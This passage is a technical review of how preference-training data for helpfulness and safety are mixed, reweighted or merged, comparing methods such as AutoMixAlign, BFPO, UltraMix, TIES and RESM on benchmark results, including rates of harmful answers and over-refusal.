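The table also shows that removing every pair with an unsafe preferred answer left 73.5% of the answers to unsafe prompts harmful. This is because the remaining data rarely trained the model to prefer a safe answer over an unsafe one that people found more helpful.

Kim and colleagues also found that GPT-4 and people disagreed widely on the PKU-SafeRLHF test questions. GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful of the methods. Five human annotators, who scored two answers to each of 100 questions, gave it 0.499 for helpfulness, compared with 0.868 for the model without preference training. For safety, SafeDPO scored 0.943 and the model without preference training scored 0.43. Kim and colleagues explain that the dataset and their human evaluation define helpfulness differently, and that GPT-4 may favour safer answers even when asked only about helpfulness. Wachi and colleagues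 avoided part of this problem by testing helpfulness on harmless questions, where safety and helpfulness seldom conflict.

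## How the mixing ratio changes the result of mixed training

When the datasets share no prompts, the mixing ratio makes no difference in the ideal theory, but it matters in a real run because it affects how far each dataset moves the model before training ends.

### Weighting by size and weighting equally

Suppose a developer has 60,000 helpfulness pairs and 6,000 safety pairs and trains in batches of 256. Shuffling the two datasets together weights them by size, so safety pairs make up 9% of the data, or about 23 pairs in each batch. The model trains on every pair once per epoch.

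To weight the datasets equally, the developer can fill half of every batch from each one. Over 66,000 draws, the length of one ordinary epoch, the model sees each safety pair 5.5 times on average and each helpfulness pair 0.55 times. Three such epochs show it each safety pair more than 16 times, which makes overfitting likely. Alternatively, the developer can keep the shuffled batches and give each safety pair ten times the loss weight of a helpfulness pair. The average gradient is the same at any given point in training, but each batch's gradient is noisier because 23 safety pairs supply half of it.

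Corrado and colleagues compared size weighting with equal sampling on three combinations of datasets. They trained a supervised fine-tuned Zephyr 7B for up to three epochs. The helpfulness data came from UltraFeedback or from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. The coding pairs came from CodeUltraFeedback and the harmlessness pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Toxigen scores are the percentage of non-toxic answers. Higher is better in every column.

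| Datasets and weighting | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MBPP | HumanEval | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.30 | 8.64 | 49.90 | 50.46 | 51.60 |
| UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, by size | 41.22 | 6.90 | – | – | 99.99 |
| UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, equal | 44.18 | 15.51 | – | – | 99.93 |
| Chatbot Arena and CodeUltraFeedback, by size | 39.74 | 15.23 | 37.77 | 47.82 | – |
| Chatbot Arena and CodeUltraFeedback, equal | 42.51 | 11.20 | 36.33 | 51.83 | – |
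| Chatbot Arena, CodeUltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, by size | 38.63 | 11.32 | 50.00 | 54.88 | 99.91 |
| Chatbot Arena, CodeUltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, equal | 47.50 | 11.78 | 27.70 | 37.80 | 99.99 |

Neither size weighting nor equal sampling is a safe default. On UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, size weighting gave an AlpacaEval score of 6.90, close to the 6.66 of a model trained only on safety data, while equal sampling reached 15.51 with almost the same Toxigen score. With three datasets, equal sampling lowered the HumanEval score to 37.80, compared with 54.88 for size weighting. MBPP, the other coding benchmark, fell just as sharply, so noise in a single benchmark is unlikely to explain the drop.

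The ratio may not be the whole cause of these gaps. Corrado and colleagues do not report how many pairs each dataset had. If they used all 63,967 UltraFeedback instructions and the PKU-SafeRLHF release with 83,400 entries, UltraFeedback would make up 43% of the mix under size weighting and 50% under equal sampling. Such a small change probably would not more than double the AlpacaEval score by itself. The models may also have trained for different lengths of time, because Corrado and colleagues saved a checkpoint every half epoch and kept the earliest one whose accuracy on held-out pairs was about as good as the best. They also evaluated only one model per method and combination, so it is unknown how much results vary randomly between runs.

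The coding results also show that a pooled model can score outside the range of its specialists. The Chatbot Arena specialist scored 44.60 on MBPP and the coding specialist 52.16, but both models trained on the pooled data scored below 38. Adding safety data to the size-weighted pool brought the MBPP score back up to 50.00, even though it reduced the share of coding pairs.

### How AutoMixAlign adjusts the ratio during training

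Corrado and colleagues designed AutoMixAlign (AMA) to find the weights during training, so the developer doesn't have to choose them in advance. The method has four steps.

1. Train one specialist by DPO on each dataset.
2. Compute each specialist's loss on every pair in its own dataset and store it with the pair.
3. Start the final model from the original weights and train it on all the datasets. For each pair, subtract the specialist's loss from the current model's loss, and replace a negative result with zero. The result is the clipped excess loss.
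4. As training proceeds, shift weight towards the dataset with the largest average clipped excess loss.

With $\theta_i$ for the weights of specialist $i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{i} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{D}_i} \max\big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta; z) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta_i; z),\; 0\big\}$$

This is a minimax problem, because training minimises the excess on whichever dataset is currently worst.

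Subtracting the specialist's loss distinguishes datasets the model has not learned yet from noisy ones. Even a specialist may have an average loss of 0.60 on a dataset where raters often disagreed, while the specialist for an easy safety dataset may reach 0.10. A method based only on raw loss would keep focusing training on the noisy dataset after the model could no longer improve on it.

Clipping the excess loss at zero stops the model from training on a pair once its loss is no higher than the specialist's. The worked pair at the start had a loss of 0.474. If the specialist's loss on that pair is 0.20, the excess is 0.274 and the model continues to train on it. If the specialist's loss is 0.55, the clipped excess and its gradient are both zero. Clipping each pair separately is stricter than comparing averages, because doing better than the specialist on one pair can't make up for doing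 worse on another. For example, excesses of +0.2 and −0.2 average to zero, but their average after clipping is 0.1.

Corrado and colleagues tested two ways to shift weight between datasets. The reweighting version, AMA-R, draws the same number of pairs from every dataset and multiplies their losses by the current weights. If two datasets start at 0.5 each and have average excesses of 0.30 and 0.05, AMA-R multiplies their weights by $e^{0.30}$ and $e^{0.05}$ and rescales them to 0.562 and 0.438. It then combines 90% of these weights with 10% of an equal weighting, which gives 0.556 and 0.444, so no dataset's weight can fall to zero.

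AMA-S, the resampling version, uses the weights as sampling probabilities, so a dataset with a large excess supplies more of the batch. This wastes less computation when the weights are very uneven. Corrado and colleagues tested an extreme case by combining 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with ten copies of a set of 250 coding pairs and treating each copy as a separate task. AMA-R drew only one pair in eleven from the safety data, about 1,136 in the epoch, and at most 90% of the trained model's answers were non-toxic. AMA-S quickly raised the share of safety data, and the share of non-toxic answers reached almost 100%.

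For both versions, the error provably shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, but only for convex problems. Training a language model is not a convex problem, so the evidence for AMA comes from the experiments.

### Results and cost

The table gives the average over the benchmarks for each combination of datasets. "Averaged specialists" is model merging by a simple average.

| Method | UltraFeedback and safety | Chatbot Arena and coding | Chatbot Arena, coding and safety |
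|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed DPO, by size | 49.37 | 35.14 | 50.95 |
| Mixed DPO, equal | 53.21 | 35.47 | 44.96 |
| Averaged specialists | 50.51 | 39.43 | 51.50 |
| AMA-R | 53.50 | 41.75 | 54.38 |
| AMA-S | 53.81 | 40.19 | 53.18 |

Both versions of AMA have higher averages than the other three methods on every combination. Corrado and colleagues report an improvement of up to 9.42 points, which is the gap between AMA-R and equal sampling on three datasets. AMA-R leads size weighting, the better fixed rule in that case, by 3.43 points. On UltraFeedback and safety, AMA-S leads equal sampling by only 0.60 points, which is weak evidence of a difference with one model per method.

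Each specialist trains only on its own data, so together the specialists take about as many updates as one pooled run. The final model takes the same number again, so AMA needs about as much compute as two DPO runs, however many datasets there are. With the same compute, a developer could try both fixed rules and keep the better model. That model would score 0.60 points lower than the best AMA run on the first combination, 6.28 lower on the second and 3.43 lower on the third.

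An ablation on three datasets shows where the improvement comes from. Without clipping, the gradient is the same as for the ordinary DPO loss, because the specialist's loss is constant. The reported runs can therefore be grouped by sampling method and loss.

| | Ordinary DPO loss | Clipped excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 44.96 | 52.05 |
| Adaptive sampling | 51.42 | 53.18 |

With the ratio still fixed at one third each, clipping alone raises MBPP from 27.70 to 52.16, recovering most of what equal sampling lost. Equal sampling probably lowered the score by repeating a small coding dataset too often, since Corrado and colleagues found that the model overfits the coding pairs once its loss falls below the specialist's. A developer who sees this problem could stop training on one dataset early without changing the ratio.

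The evidence that the weights need to keep changing during training is weaker. Corrado and colleagues also fixed the weights at the averages from an AMA-S run. This scored 54.09 with reweighting, nearly the same as AMA-R's 54.38, but only 50.70 with resampling, which is below the score for fixed equal shares.

Averaging the specialists' weights beat both pooled runs on two of the three combinations. The result also depended on the share given to each specialist. On UltraFeedback and safety, raising the helpfulness specialist's share from 50% to 75% increased the AlpacaEval score from 12.21 to 15.69 but lowered the Toxigen score from 99.96 to 78.17. On Chatbot Arena and coding, giving the Chatbot Arena specialist a 75% share produced an average score of 40.43, slightly above that of AMA-S.

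### A balanced pool that produced an unsafe model

Toxigen tests for hateful language, so a score near 100 doesn't show that a model refuses dangerous requests. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested such requests directly in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, the base model of Zephyr, on a pool of 30,000 UltraFeedback pairs and 30,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, with a beta of 0.01. They then used a classifier to count harmless answers to four sets of prompts.

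| Training | AlpacaEval | RealToxicityPrompts | AdvBench | ALERT | ALERT Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness only | 10.99 | 85.82 | 20.19 | 79.08 | 66.68 |
| DPO, safety only | 4.34 | 87.74 | 100.00 | 99.91 | 99.98 |
| DPO, pooled | 14.71 | 82.49 | 4.23 | 38.64 | 33.46 |
| IPO, pooled | 13.15 | 86.41 | 88.65 | 96.00 | 88.00 |
| BFPO, pooled | 13.33 | 87.32 | 98.65 | 98.56 | 96.42 |

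The pooled DPO model gave harmful answers to almost 96% of the AdvBench requests, even though half of the pool was safety data. It did worse than the model trained without safety pairs. The methods scored almost the same on RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model can continue a text without becoming toxic, so toxicity tests alone could miss this kind of failure.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a simple mixture tends to bias the model towards the helpfulness data. That can't be the full explanation, because such a bias should at worst reproduce the helpfulness-only model. However, the helpfulness-only model is the public Zephyr-7B-beta, whose supervised training differed from that of the pooled models, and this could account for some of the difference between them.

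The loss function also mattered. IPO is a variant of DPO that steers each margin towards a fixed target instead of widening it indefinitely. On the same pooled data, IPO produced 89.76% harmless answers on average, compared with 39.71% for DPO, so a 50:50 ratio could still produce a fairly safe model. Zhang and colleagues used the same beta for every method and did not tune it for DPO, so DPO may well be able to do better on this pool.

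Their own method, BFPO, also sets a target for each margin, but the target depends on safety. The targets below are for the margin of the more helpful answer over the less helpful one, before division by beta.

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A single constant shifts all four targets and changes the balance between safety and helpfulness without changing the data. When Zhang and colleagues raised this constant from 0.5 to 0.9, the average rate of harmless answers rose from 95.24% to 96.66%, but AlpacaEval fell from 13.33 to 7.21. Lowering it to 0.1 reduced the rate of harmless answers to 87.39% and left AlpacaEval almost unchanged at 13.61. These results suggest that raising the share of safety data until no harmful answers remain could also make a model much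 less helpful.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether every batch needs the same balance. With the constant at zero, BFPO gave 92.87% harmless answers when each batch drew equally from both datasets and 88.76% when batches came from randomly shuffled data. The AlpacaEval score rose from 12.76 with balanced batches to 15.59 with random ones. Both versions use two datasets of equal size, so random batches should deviate from an equal split only by chance. A random batch of 64 pairs would typically contain between 28 and 36 safety pairs. Such small deviations seem unlikely to matter this much, and the differences in scores may be ordinary variation between runs.

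Another of their experiments is relevant to the choice between pooling the data and training in stages. They collected 1,500 harmful prompts on which the finished Zephyr-7B-beta had failed and used its own answers as preference data for a second DPO stage. The share of harmless answers rose from 62.94% to 74.39%, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 10.99 to 13.07. These 1,500 pairs in a separate stage led to a much safer model than 30,000 general safety pairs in a pool. The two setups differ in the source of the data as well as the schedule, so pairs aimed at the model's mistakes might have worked just as well inside the pool.

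### Measuring the conflict between datasets

A developer who knew in advance which objectives conflict could concentrate on the ratio between those. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, propose a score for this, called Alignment Dimension Conflict (ADC). They first train a reward model on all $n$ objectives together and record its accuracy $u_s$ on each objective $s$. Then they make $n$ copies, train each copy further on a single objective $i$, and record the new accuracies $\bar u_{i,s}$ on all the others. Only the losses count:

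$$\text{ADC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{s \neq i} \big(\min\{\bar u_{i,s} - u_s,\, 0\}\big)^2$$

If extra helpfulness training lowers harmlessness accuracy by 6 points and extra harmlessness training lowers helpfulness by 2 points, the score is (36 + 4)/2 = 20. Two drops of 4 points would give a lower score, 16, because squaring gives larger drops more weight.

The procedure is in effect a small sequential experiment that trains first on pooled data and then on one objective. It measures forgetting in reward models, not DPO models, though both use the Bradley-Terry loss. Random error also inflates the ADC score because gains never cancel losses. If accuracy changes were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, ADC would still average about 1.1, so low scores should be compared with results from repeated runs.

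Wu and colleagues also built a dataset, Hummer, to reduce conflict between objectives in the data itself. GPT-4 described 400 UltraFeedback pairs in terms of 37 qualities, then condensed these to six: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. It scored every pair on all six, and each pair was assigned to the quality on which its two answers differed most. A pair therefore never has two opposed labels, although the objectives can still interfere through the shared weights.

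To train a reward model on the six parts, Wu and colleagues adjust the sampling share $\lambda_i$ of each one every 128 steps:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \eta\,(\bar u - u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the current accuracy on part $i$, $\bar u$ is the average over all parts and $\eta$ sets how fast the shares change. The shares are then rescaled to sum to one. This method needs no specialists, so it takes less compute than AMA. However, low accuracy can also come from noisy labels. If no model can exceed 65% on one part and the others reach 85%, that part's share keeps growing without improving its accuracy. AMA avoids this by comparing the model with a specialist.

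### UltraMix: selecting pairs as well as shares

Changing the mixing ratio changes the weight of a dataset's good and bad pairs together, whereas filtering can separate them. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public DPO datasets under identical training, then built a mixture called UltraMix from parts of all five. The best single dataset was TuluDPO, the mixture behind the open Tulu 3 models. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback, a separate reward model's scores matched the preference label on only 70–80% of the pairs. Giving one of these four more weight also gives more weight to its doubtful labels.

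For the first version of UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues kept pairs with a well-written prompt, a preferred answer that the reward model also ranked higher, and a fairly high reward for that answer. For the coding dataset, they kept only pairs in the top fifth by reward, so that code would not dominate. This left 170,000 pairs. They then added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and finally 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning. The final dataset has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO.

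| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | Qwen-2.5-7B, average | Qwen-2.5-7B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.09 | 72.45 | 56.55 | 68.06 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 80.35 | 59.56 | 78.04 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 79.38 | 60.48 | 77.28 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 80.19 | 61.62 | 78.67 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 81.13 | 62.05 | 79.88 |

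When Djuhera and colleagues added the last 3,000 pairs, which make up less than 2% of the mixture, the average score rose by 0.19 to 0.68 points in all eight models they tested. The gains are small, but their consistency makes chance a less likely explanation.

It is harder to say that the task ratio caused it, because the reported shares don't fit the recipe. Information seeking reportedly grew from 33.4% to 38.7% when the 3,000 pairs were added, but even if all of them had been of this type, its share would have reached only 34.5%. The mathematics share reportedly fell from 24.8% to 22.1% in a step that, according to the description, added only mathematics and code. This doesn't affect the comparison of whole datasets, but the study can't support recommending a particular ratio.

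The coding results suggest that a model can do well on an objective that makes up only a modest share of its training data. Training Llama on the coding dataset alone raised HumanEval from 57.93 to 70.68 but cut ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, from 54.95 to 45.05. Training on UltraMix, which has a reported coding share of 12.9%, kept about 87% of the HumanEval gain, reaching 69.05, and raised ARC-Challenge to 58.70. None of the 14 benchmarks tests safety or over-refusal, so these results don't show whether a 13% share would be enough for harmlessness.

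### How much safety data a mixture needs

A direct test of the mixing ratio would hold the total number of pairs fixed, vary the share of safety pairs, and measure both harmful answers and over-refusal at each ratio. The most relevant experiments from 2025 and 2026 instead change the amount of safety data, how its pairs are built, or the training stage.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found little benefit from training on more safety pairs. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on these pairs and then attacked it with prompts that try to suppress refusals. The attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time after training on 2,000 unfiltered pairs, 25.0% after 5,000 unfiltered pairs, and 24.0% after a filtered set of 1,000. These are single runs, so the three rates are effectively tied. If the result holds more widely, enlarging the safety share of a mix with pairs of the same kind would mostly reduce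 the share left for other objectives.

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) measured how a DPO stage on safety data affected both safety and over-refusal. Unsafe answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, fell from about 14% to 6%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from about 8% to 19%. When the researchers chose the preference pairs by a standard sampling method, the model became 100% safe but over-refusal reached 48%, so the choice of pairs affected over-refusal more than the DPO stage itself did.

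The wording of the preferred refusals may be one reason. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote under a system prompt instructing it to refuse. The model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, and training towards them inflated the refusal rate and caused severe forgetting. Training towards the model's own refusals had neither side effect. This fits the severe over-refusal that Lou and colleagues saw after sequential DPO on stock refusals. A developer with this problem could try rewriting the refusals before reducing their share of the training mix.

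Over-refusal can decline during safety DPO. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts after supervised fine-tuning on safety data in Hausa. A DPO stage cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful test prompt. The excess refusals came from the supervised fine-tuning, so the share of safety pairs in the DPO data did not cause them.

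Training on safety pairs can also fail to change what a model writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to teach refusals to a small Portuguese model with DPO. In one, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy and margins on its training pairs but refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The test is very small, but successful training would probably have produced at least one refusal. The report attributes the failure to DPO comparing two complete answers, while behaviour depends on the first few words the model generates, where a strong tendency to comply can remain. An experiment that varied the share of safety pairs but measured only margins would have missed this failure at every ratio.

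## Merging separately trained models instead of mixing their data

A developer who mixes datasets has to choose the ratio before or during training, and changing it means training again. With merging, the developer can try different balances after training by combining the weights of the saved specialist models in different proportions. But training never optimizes the combined weights directly, so the developer has to test the merged model to find out whether the specialists work well together.

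### Weight averages and task vectors

Apart from simple weight averaging, most merging methods start from task vectors. A task vector $\tau_i$ is the change that training made to the starting weights $\theta_0$, and task arithmetic adds these changes together:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i$$

Setting $\lambda$ to $1/n$ gives the equal average of $n$ specialists, while setting it to 1 keeps the full change from each.

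If the changes are small, log-probabilities respond to them roughly in proportion. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, use this approximation to analyse merged DPO models. For a single answer it gives

$$\log \pi_{\text{merged}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x) \approx \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Each term in the sum is approximately the change that one specialist makes by itself. When $\lambda$ is 1, the specialists' implicit rewards add, as they do in ideal sequential DPO. An equal average of two specialists halves both rewards, like doubling beta, so a comparison of merging and mixing also depends on how far each model has moved.

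The approximation gets worse as the specialists' weights move further from their starting values. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that merging models trained to convergence gave no better results than merging models trained for one epoch. Corrado and colleagues trained each specialist for three epochs before averaging, so AutoMixAlign might have beaten the averaged model by less if the specialists had been trained for fewer epochs.

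### Two updates that cancel in one weight

Suppose two specialists changed four weights as follows.

| Weight | Helpfulness change | Safety change | Average | Sum | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40 | −0.38 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.40 |
| B | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| C | +0.30 | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| D | +0.01 | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.26 | +0.25 |

The two specialists' changes to weight A almost cancel, so both averaging and summing them lose part of what each specialist learned. Averaging also roughly halves the changes to weights C and D, where the specialists hardly conflict.

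TIES is meant to avoid both problems. It resets each specialist's smallest changes to zero (here the +0.02 and the +0.01), chooses a sign for every weight, usually the one with the larger total, and averages only the remaining changes with that sign. Weight A therefore gets the helpfulness specialist's full +0.40, and the safety change is dropped because it was smaller by 0.02. This method doesn't measure which change matters more for behaviour.

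DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes half of them, it doubles the others. In weight A, the sum is then +0.80, −0.76, +0.04 or 0, each with a probability of one quarter. The expected sum is still +0.02, but both changes remain in only a quarter of such weights. DARE-TIES applies the TIES steps after the random deletion.

### Merging by singular vectors

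TIES and DARE treat every weight separately, although the weights in a layer form a matrix and work together. Singular value decomposition writes the change to a matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$\Delta = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term responds to inputs along the direction $v_k$ and adds an output along $u_k$, with strength $s_k$. A method called TSVM keeps the strongest terms from each specialist, then adjusts their directions so that those from different specialists are at right angles. If the main safety term responds to a direction 60 degrees away from that of the main helpfulness term, an input along the helpfulness direction also triggers half of the safety change, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. At right angles, it triggers none. A drawback is that the merged terms are no longer exactly the ones the specialists learned. The adjustment also can't resolve a contradiction,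 where two objectives require different answers to the same input.

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) extend TSVM in two ways and call the result RESM. In each layer, RESM multiplies a specialist's terms by that specialist's share of all outlier weight changes, defined as those more than three standard deviations above their row's average. This formula gives specialists with more outliers more influence, although Yang and colleagues say it gives them less.

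RESM also sets the number of terms to keep in each layer. For a layer of width $d$, it keeps $d(0.2 + 0.6\,\Omega)$ terms, where $\Omega$ is the share of weight changes smaller than 0.1. With these printed settings, RESM probably keeps about 80% of the terms in every layer, because practically all the weight changes would be below 0.1. The learning rate was at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and the Adam optimiser changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a change of 0.1 would take about 200,000 steps, or over 25 million preference pairs in batches of 128.

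### Why DPO updates may interfere less

Sasaki and Sato argue that DPO produces weight changes that are easier to merge than those from supervised fine-tuning. The DPO gradient for a pair is the difference between the gradients for its two answers. If the answers share many tokens, especially at the beginning, much of the two gradients cancels out and few weights change much. In five models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, over 90% of the entries in a typical DPO gradient were close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% for supervised fine-tuning.

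They also measured how strongly training on one objective would affect another. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data from HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback, this interference was 11 to 35 times lower for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning in two GPT-2 models. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the DPO gradient is multiplied by beta and the supervised fine-tuning gradient is not. A beta of 0.1 would make the interference ten times smaller without changing which weights the two objectives use. DPO still does better on a measure that doesn't depend on scale, the overlap between the weights most affected by helpfulness and those most affected by harmlessness. In GPT-2 Medium, this overlap was 11.4% for DPO and 49.3% for supervised fine-tuning.

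Merging the two GPT-2 Medium specialists lowered their performance scores by about 0.03 when they were trained with DPO and by 0.10 to 0.11 when trained with supervised fine-tuning. Sasaki and Sato did not train a model on the pooled data, so this is evidence about which specialists merge well, but it does not test merging against mixing. They also note that the cancellation depends on shared tokens. A stock refusal and a detailed answer share little text, so such safety pairs may produce broader changes.

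### Twelve merges against three mixtures

Yang and colleagues compared merging and mixing directly, using DPO to train all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. They trained one specialist model on each group for one epoch, then used the merging methods to combine the five specialists.

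The three mixtures drew on all ten datasets. One used the best of several hand-picked ratios, one selected data with the reward model ArmoRM, and one filtered data with the conflict score from the Hummer project. The merging methods included weight averages, TIES, DARE, TSVM and several related methods. DELLA deletes weight changes at random but is less likely to delete large ones, Breadcrumbs removes both the largest and the smallest, and Model Stock stays closer to the starting model when the specialists' weight changes point in different directions.

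The table gives the average relative gain over the starting model in per cent.

| Method | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, hand-picked ratio | 3.85 | 0.18 |
| Mixture, ArmoRM | 7.68 | 1.21 |
| Mixture, Hummer | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Weight average | 7.39 | 0.04 |
| Rewarded Soup (adjustable average) | 9.60 | −0.16 |
| Model Stock | 1.68 | 0.34 |
| Task arithmetic | 2.83 | 0.60 |
| TIES | 0.49 | 0.99 |
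| DARE | 6.16 | 0.56 |
| DARE-TIES | 5.10 | 1.58 |
| DELLA | 10.95 | 0.50 |
| DELLA-TIES | 11.10 | 0.69 |
| Breadcrumbs | 9.24 | −0.26 |
| Breadcrumbs-TIES | 10.15 | 1.54 |
| TSVM | 13.00 | 2.45 |
| RESM | 14.97 | 3.36 |

RESM leads on both models. Of the twelve existing merging methods, only three beat the best mixture on Llama-3 and only three on Mistral, and only TSVM does so on both. Breadcrumbs-TIES beats the best mixture by 0.01 points on Mistral but trails it by 0.01 on Llama-3. The median merge gained 8.3% on Llama-3 and 0.6% on Mistral, against 7.7% and 1.2% for the median mixture. Merging in general thus has no clear advantage here. Picking the best result after the test also favors merging, since there are twelve merging methods to pick from and only three mixtures.

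The paper overstates the average harmlessness score of the Hummer mixture on Llama-3. It reports 73.21, but the two scores, 92.10 and 50.11, average 71.11. With the correct figure, the mixture gains about 9%, and six of the twelve existing merges gain more.

On Llama-3, a model trained only on the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with no merging, gained 9.68%, which was a larger gain than eight of the twelve merges achieved. On Mistral, the same training lowered the score by 2.35%, mostly because honesty fell from 62.17 to 50.60.

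### What the gain of 14.97% consists of

The overall gain is the average of the relative changes in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Honesty is the share of answers without hallucinations on HaluEval-Wild. Harmlessness is the mean of the scores on SaladBench, which tests for unsafe answers, and OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal. Higher is better on both. The last column shows the gain with SaladBench as the only measure of harmlessness.

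| Llama-3 | Helpfulness | Honesty | SaladBench | OR-Bench | Gain without OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 | – |
| Hummer mixture | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 | 2.5% |
| Weight average | 59.63 | 57.78 | 91.72 | 41.48 | 3.3% |
| TSVM | 59.30 | 56.20 | 89.43 | 67.76 | 1.3% |
| RESM | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 | 2.9% |

RESM raised the OR-Bench score by 42.3 points. This added 21.15 points to the harmlessness average, a relative increase of 35.8% because the average started at only 59.07. Averaged over three objectives, that increase contributes 11.9 percentage points, so a single benchmark accounts for about 80% of the 14.97% average gain. The SaladBench score fell from 91.16 to 89.92. That drop is about 1.3 standard errors for tests of 1,817 prompts, so it may be chance, but RESM did not make Llama-3 noticeably safer.

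The 42-point reduction in over-refusal is useful and, on 1,319 prompts, far larger than random error would explain. But the headline gain comes mostly from correcting a model that started out refusing too much. When OR-Bench is excluded, a plain weight average does slightly better than RESM, and TSVM falls below the mixture. The remaining differences in honesty are also uncertain, since RESM leads the mixture by 2.6 points on HaluEval-Wild, where each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points because there are only 500 prompts.

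RESM's gain on Mistral is smaller but better balanced. Mistral started at 74.68 on OR-Bench, which left much less room for improvement. RESM raised OR-Bench to 80.25 and SaladBench from 78.07 to 84.25, while honesty fell from 62.17 to 61.50. Without OR-Bench, RESM's gain would still be 3.4%, compared with 2.2% for the Hummer mixture.

The helpfulness average underweights MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, because it combines MT-Bench scores out of 10 with seven benchmarks scored out of 100. A one-point gain on MT-Bench would be a large improvement, but it would raise the average by only 0.125. On Llama-3, the mixture beats RESM on this average. Yang and colleagues suggest that nearly every preference dataset also rewards some form of helpfulness, so the specialist models can learn conflicting forms of it, for example in coding and general knowledge.

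### A sequential run in three stages

Yang and colleagues also trained both models in sequence, first on helpfulness with honesty, then on helpfulness with harmlessness, and finally on helpfulness alone.

| Model and stage | Helpfulness | Honesty | SaladBench | OR-Bench | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, start | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 | – |
| Llama-3, stage 1 | 59.86 | 56.00 | 90.86 | 39.80 | 5.70% |
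| Llama-3, stage 2 | 58.09 | 52.20 | 90.55 | 77.95 | 13.00% |
| Llama-3, stage 3 | 58.72 | 53.20 | 90.63 | 71.61 | 12.21% |
| Mistral, start | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 | – |
| Mistral, stage 1 | 41.18 | 61.33 | 78.74 | 77.23 | −0.16% |
| Mistral, stage 2 | 41.88 | 56.40 | 82.76 | 78.54 | −1.09% |
| Mistral, stage 3 | 42.29 | 57.40 | 80.77 | 83.16 | 0.35% |

The scores don't support their conclusion that forgetting "paradoxically" improved the balance between the three objectives. Honesty ends 0.3 points below the starting model on Llama-3 and 4.8 below it on Mistral. The overall gain on Llama-3 comes entirely from OR-Bench, and every other column in the table ends slightly lower than it began. The simplest explanation is that the new data taught the model to refuse less. To show that forgetting helped, an experiment would have to prevent it, for instance by adding old examples, and find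 a worse balance.

The share of the drop in honesty that counts as forgetting differs between the models. On Mistral, training on the second-stage data cut honesty by 11.6 points when applied directly to the starting model, but by only 4.9 points after stage 1. This looks like the conflict between datasets that Bhandari and colleagues found on HH-RLHF. On Llama-3, each of the three groups of data raised honesty when used alone, but training on them in sequence ended with no gain. That is more typical of forgetting, but the changes are close to the test's random error.

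The run also allows a rough comparison between sequential and mixed DPO. The sequential model gained more than the best mixture on Llama-3 (12.21% against the printed 10.16%) and less on Mistral (0.35% against 1.53%). Without OR-Bench, the sequential gains fall to −0.4% on Llama-3 and −0.9% on Mistral, so the mixture leads on both. The sequential model was trained on only seven of the ten datasets, so the schedule is not the only difference.

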